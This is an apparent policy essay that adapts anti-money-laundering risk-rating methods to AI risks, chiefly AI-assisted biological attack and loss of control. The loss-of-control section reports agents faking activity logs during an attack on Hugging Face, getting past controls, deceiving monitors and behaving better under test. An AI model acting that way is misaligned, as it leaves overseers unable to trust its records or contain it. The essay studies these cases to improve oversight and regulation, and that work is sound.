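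Such a rule could lead to over-reporting, as in banking. If only one in a million of two billion agent runs looked suspicious, a developer would have 2,000 cases to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping most reports short, letting companies combine less urgent cases in periodic reports, and giving officials the power to investigate when a short report raises concerns. Officials could also narrow the categories once they understood a type of incident well.

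Warning the victim of an AI break-in requires a separate rule. Banks must keep suspicion reports secret from the customer, who may be a criminal, but when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the system's owner is the victim and needs to know quickly to repair the flaw. Lawmakers could require developers to tell both the owner and the national cybersecurity agency, so that a warning would not depend on someone checking a general inbox.

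## Rating one AI risk with the anti-money-laundering method

None of the new AI laws requires a government to publish its own rating of a risk such as biological attack. An AML-style rating might cover a scenario in which a person without expert training uses a frontier AI model to carry out a biological attack that kills many people. Nobody has recorded such an attack in any country, so an assessor has no cases to count. The threat and vulnerability scores in this example are illustrative.

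### Scoring the threat and the vulnerability

Very few people intend to cause an epidemic. The best-documented worrying cases of capability involve trained people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), scientists in five cases used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The biodefense scholar Gregory Koblentz told Gounder that it was impossible to tell whether the work was linked to a state weapons program.

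An assessor could reasonably score the amateur threat at 1 on the European Commission's scale of 1 to 4, though a more worried assessor might choose 2. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned in October that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026).

The vulnerability is the model, which may give an amateur knowledge that used to take years of training. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices who had only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based biology tasks. An assessor who relies on these results and ignores safeguards could score vulnerability at 4.

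The Commission's formula then gives a high rating:

(0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 4) = 2.8 out of 4

A common alternative is to multiply the scores, which makes the same risk look minor:

1 × 4 = 4 out of 16

The choice of formula can also reverse the order of two risks. The table compares the scores for the biological attack with the Commission's 2022 scores for terrorist financing through football.

| Risk | Threat | Vulnerability | Weighted sum (maximum 4) | Product (maximum 16) |
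|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack, no safeguards | 1 | 4 | 2.8 (high) | 4 |
| Same, with a more worried assessor | 2 | 4 | 3.2 (high) | 8 |
| Same as the first row, but with some safeguards | 1 | 3 | 2.2 (medium) | 3 |
| Terrorist financing through football | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 (medium) | 5 |

The weighted sum puts the unsafeguarded biological attack above football, while the product puts it below.

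The argument for multiplying the scores is that an attack needs both an attacker and a useful tool. But the scores are only rankings, so a threat of 2 need not be twice as large as a threat of 1. If each step stood for a tenfold increase, adding the scores would be correct, because adding exponents multiplies the underlying quantities (10¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁵). Labels such as "lowly significant" don't specify how big a step is, so an assessor can't tell which formula is right.

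### Why a third score would not fix the rating

Both results would be the same whether the attack killed ten people or a million, because neither formula includes consequence. Omitting it may be defensible for money laundering, but the possible harm from a biological attack varies by a factor of 100,000 or more.

An assessor could add a consequence score from 1 to 4, or plot likelihood against severity in a risk matrix. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) criticizes risk matrices on mathematical grounds. Each cell covers a wide range of values, so risks of very different sizes can fall in the same cell, and a smaller risk can get a worse rating than a larger one. Organizations were using these matrices in fields from terrorism analysis to highway construction, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions.

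Suppose a matrix counts a probability above 10% a year as high and a death toll above 1,000 as high. A risk is rated high if both are high and medium if only one is.

| Risk | Annual probability | Deaths if it happens | Matrix rating | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 1,100 | High | 121 |
| B | 1% | 1,000,000 | Medium | 10,000 |
| C | 20% | 100 | Medium | 20 |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B's expected deaths are about 83 times higher. It also gives B and C the same rating, although B's expected deaths are 500 times higher than C's. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats a real example from Cox, in which a US military standard leads assessors to rank two fuel leaks illogically.

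Cox showed that matrices do worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and can then rank risks less accurately than chance. A government list that includes both online fraud and biological attacks fits that description. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that Cox proved a matrix agrees with the underlying numerical ranking only under certain conditions, although people widely believe that it reflects that ranking.

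Talbot (2018) accepts many of Cox's points but finds matrices useful for keeping a workshop on track and presenting complicated data clearly. An assessor could use a matrix to display results after estimating probability and harm separately, but should not use it to produce those results.

### What forecasters expected

Ferwerda and Reuter's measure of risk relies on an observed frequency, so an assessor of an unmaterialized risk has to use an estimated probability instead:

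Expected deaths a year = annual probability × deaths if it happens

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published such probabilities in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The participants then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached various capabilities.

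The median expert put the annual probability at 0.3%. If AI matched the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the estimate rose to 1.5%. Multiplying by 100,000 deaths gives:

- 0.003 × 100,000 = 300 expected deaths a year before
- 0.015 × 100,000 = 1,500 expected deaths a year after

These are minimum figures, because 100,000 deaths was the smallest epidemic that counted. If epidemics averaged 2.5 million deaths, the figures would be 7,500 and 37,500.

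The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards, so the results can be read as inherent and residual risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, the median probability was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%, if AI companies also blocked jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The screening would resemble the checks banks make on their customers.

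The participants were much less accurate about timing. Most did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Tests by the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that o3 matched them by April 2025, months after the survey.

The risk should then have been 1.5%, by the experts' own reasoning. But when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, their median estimate was again 0.3%. The second group may have been less worried than the first. People may also give a test less weight once AI has passed it. If so, a forecast of the form "if AI can do this, the risk will be that" is a poor basis for a rule unless somebody commits to acting on it.

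### What happened in the laboratory

A high score on a test does not prove that a model can help an amateur do physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do so in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models from mid-2025 with their safety classifiers turned off.

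The AI made no significant difference. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI got further through most of the procedures, even when they did not finish.

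Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports on the survey of 77 forecasters who had predicted the trial's results. Their median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would succeed. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16%. A government that consulted only virologists would have been further off than one that consulted good forecasters, but the groups were small and one trial does not settle who predicts better.

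Forecasters expected AI to pass the written test later than it did, and they overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. An assessor therefore can't correct expert estimates by moving them all in the same direction.

After learning the trial results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median probability of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before that, the middle half of their estimates had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, those estimates imply between 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They may have learned from this information, but people also tend to move toward a group's opinion, which Italy's consensus rule encouraged AML experts to do.

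The trial's findings may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, including on a step that required only a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, only 29 reached the hands-on part of one task with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice may therefore explain part of the poor result, which some observers had blamed on the difficulty of laboratory work. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could find that AI helps more.

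### Models that break the risk into parts

Test results and surveys leave out much of what separates a capable model from an actual attack. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. An assessor should first describe each step from the danger to the harm, then estimate how likely and how damaging the harm is. Turner (2026) examines the gap between biosecurity test results and real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*.

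Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model of this kind for attacks by individuals or very small groups. It multiplies six quantities:

1. How many people there are in each category of training
2. What share could make a virus
3. What share would get past the other obstacles without being stopped
4. What share would try in a given year
5. How likely an attack is to start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people
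6. How many people such an epidemic would kill

The AML method would treat the fourth as part of the threat, the second as a product of both the attacker's skill and the model's help, and the last as the consequence.

Righetti estimated the annual probability of such an epidemic at 0.15%. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus and helped them plan, with no new safeguards, the estimate rose to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are medians from many simulations, so they do not equal the central probability multiplied by the central death toll.

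The model also shows why separate threat and vulnerability scores can mislead. If AI enabled a tenth of all science graduates to make a virus but made no more of them willing to try, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million of them tried each year, the figure would exceed 100,000. Righetti thinks easier attacks may tempt more people, so vulnerability can increase the threat. Ferwerda and Reuter made the same objection to separate scores for money laundering.

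Eleven reviewers, six specialists and five superforecasters, reached similar medians. But they had read Righetti's reasoning before giving their own estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

| Source | What it estimates | Without the AI capability | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
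| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% | 0.7%, if AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The central estimates are surprisingly close, considering that none is based on an actual attack, but they measure different things. For example, Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, while Righetti covered only deliberate attacks by a few people. The ranges are also very wide. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with the AI capability is 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

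The uncertainty grows with each step toward real harm. The reviewers' ranges spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the probability of an epidemic, and 1,000 for deaths. More laboratory trials would narrow the first range but do little to narrow the third, which depends heavily on very rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

The problem remains even in a field with many real incidents, such as cybersecurity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack by estimating the number of attackers, how often each attacks, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, first without AI and then with it. In seven of the nine scenarios, current AI increased the expected damage.

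Nine human experts made estimates for one of the nine scenarios, and language models playing the part of experts made estimates for all of them. For the scenario that both assessed, the humans expected a much larger increase than the models did, in places more than ten times as large. One human's estimate with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. The consistency checks that Ferwerda and Reuter recommend would have caught this.

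Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish them so that readers can see which step the experts disagree about, which a rating of "high" would hide. An assessor could use the biological models in the same way. If the dispute is over how many people would try, the police and intelligence services may be able to help. If it is over how much an AI model helps a novice, someone can run another trial.

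An estimate with such a wide range can still support a decision. A cheap safeguard may be worthwhile even if the risk is at the bottom of the range, but the decision on a safeguard that would stop a useful technology altogether may depend on which end of the range is closer to the truth. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AMLA's method has a modest guarantee of this kind, since a bank with the highest inherent risk cannot get a low residual score.

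### Loss of control

Loss of control over an AI system, which the EU code also requires developers to assess, is harder to rate because the system is both the threat and the vulnerability. In the biological example, the attacker is the threat and the model is the vulnerability.

The scoring method then breaks down. A more capable system could do more damage and would also be harder to contain, so one test result raises both scores. If both equal *x*, the Commission's formula gives:

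0.4*x* + 0.6*x* = *x*

The calculation returns the judgment that the assessor put in.

The closest AML parallel to an AI system is a bank employee who helps launderers, because that person is both a threat and part of the bank's defenses. Banks address this by having someone else check the employee's work. An assessor of AI could likewise replace threat and vulnerability with two questions that need different evidence. The first is what the system can do and tends to do, and the second is how well the controls around it work. Developers can answer the second by testing internet restrictions, monitoring and shutdown procedures separately from the model.

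This separation is incomplete, because a capable system may interfere with its own controls. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, so the logs were no longer independent evidence. A system might also behave better in a test than in use. Criminals also behave well in front of inspectors, but an AML assessor can learn about them from victims, informants and other banks.

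Loss of control has one advantage over biological attack for an assessor: lesser incidents occur, such as OpenAI's published cases of misbehaving agents. An assessor can treat them as precursors, events that could have become a catastrophe if more had gone wrong. If *n* incidents occur in a year and each has a chance *q* of escalating, then:

Probability of a catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose there are 20 incidents a year. The annual probability that at least one escalates is about 0.2% if one in 10,000 incidents would escalate, and about 18% if one in 100 would. The number of incidents matters much less than the chance of escalation, which nobody has measured. The number also depends on how hard developers look, much as the number of suspicious activity reports depends on how banks monitor.

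A more informative record would list the controls an agent faced in each incident and which ones worked. An agent that got past three of four controls is a more serious warning than ten agents that each got past one. But assessors should not multiply the controls' failure rates as if they were independent, because an agent that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive them all.

Even a full record of precursors would miss forms of the danger that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, then estimate their probability and cost. US insurers already do part of this. Under a federal terrorism insurance program, they have had to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta.

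That exercise estimates the losses from the bomb, not its probability. For loss of control, the probability is harder to estimate than the losses, and a vivid scenario can make an unlikely event feel likely. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the opposite effect, because writing down every step a catastrophe needs can expose how implausible some steps are.

Developers have so far mostly rated AI risks in words rather than numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the overall risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as very low, according to the news site SOFX. Without a number or a range, a government cannot compare "very low" with the 0.15% in Righetti's model.

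### An entry for a register of unmaterialized risks

The UK's National Risk Register plots dangers from pandemics to cyberattacks by likelihood and impact, as Touzet and colleagues describe. A register for risks with no recorded cases would also need to show how much evidence supports each rating, because a position on a chart does not show this. A draft entry for the biological attack might look like this.

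| Field | Illustrative entry, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk | A person without expert training uses a frontier AI model in a biological attack that kills at least 10,000 people |
| Evidence | No known case. In a 2025 trial, AI did not significantly improve novices' success in the laboratory, but models have improved since. The five worrying biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved scientists |
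| Detection effort | Authorities would notice an epidemic but might mistake its cause. Developers monitor their own services. The share of attempts they would catch is unknown |
| Estimate with range | 0.15% a year (0.02% to 1.4%), or 2,000 expected deaths a year (146 to 35,000). If AI gives novices substantial help and there are no new safeguards: 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Confidence is low |
| Trigger | A developer plans to release a notably more capable model, and no laboratory trial of that model or a similar one has ruled out a rise of 10 percentage points in novices' success. A confirmed attempt by a novice also counts |
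| Required action | The developer blocks and monitors dangerous requests before release. The government requires suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders |
| Owner | A named official with the power to order both actions |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or 30 days after a trigger, whichever comes first |

The estimate and the 10-point figure both come from Righetti, so the trigger approximately matches the condition under which the estimated risk rises. Righetti's condition differs in that it also requires help with planning and concerns a longer laboratory task than the 2025 trial tested.

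The trigger's wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. If the trigger instead required a statistically significant rise, a trial as small as the one in 2025 would miss a real 10-point rise about 40% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about 170 people in each group, more than twice as many as that trial had.

By a standard calculation, the 2025 results are compatible with a rise of no more than about 7 points, so the trial would have cleared the models it tested, but it would not clear a notably more capable model from 2026. A developer that objected could pay for a larger trial, but the last one took eight weeks in the laboratory and its results appeared six months later. The government would have to decide whether to delay the release that long or allow it with the safeguards in place.

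The trigger does not depend on the absence of attacks so far, because the record is too short to be strong evidence. Models that match leading virologists on a written test have existed for less than two years, so the rule of three gives no useful upper limit on the annual probability of an attack.

In the UK, one new candidate to own the entry is the AI Threat Assessment Centre that MI5 is launching (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). Intelligence officers could help estimate how many people would try, which laboratory trials cannot measure. But if the center can only advise, the owner should be a minister or regulator who can require safeguards.

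Each field responds to something that went wrong in AML, though none of them solves the problem completely.

| Field | AML failure it answers | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The FATF's scan of AI and deepfakes mixed real cases with speculation | Developers withholding results |
| Detection effort | Gibraltar had no prosecutions, but its firms mostly checked names against lists | Methods that no monitor is designed to notice |
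| Estimate with range | The EU gave crowdfunding the same score for well-documented and barely documented abuse, and left out consequence | Experts who are wrong in the same direction |
| Trigger | The FATF warned about mass adoption of stablecoins without defining it | A danger that arrives by a route the trigger does not cover |
| Required action | Commonwealth Bank rated its deposit machines high-risk in 2015 and added no suitable controls | Safeguards that exist but do not work |
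| Owner | Warnings about Danske Bank's Estonian branch went to many people, and nobody closed the business for years | An owner with a reason to look away |
| Review date | The UK left its cryptoasset rating at medium for more than four and a half years | A review that changes nothing |

The last row is a real concern, because the US Treasury left its $10,000 limit unchanged for years after Congress ordered a review. The register could reduce the problem by specifying what happens if the owner misses the review date. For example, the required action could take effect automatically and stay in force until someone completes the review.

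A loss-of-control entry would need different contents. The evidence field could list precursor incidents and the controls that failed in each. The estimate might have to stay blank until someone can defend a figure for how likely such incidents are to escalate. The trigger could be an agent getting past a set number of controls, so the developer would not have to establish what the agent intended.

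A single developer's entry would not show whether dangerous users had moved to another company's model. In one of Anthropic's five cases, a group tied to a military research institute asked Claude for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more harmful or easier to spread. When Claude refused, the group took the request to another company's model with weaker safeguards, according to Gounder. Anthropic did not disclose which model it was or whether it answered. A government that kept the register could ask both companies for those details.
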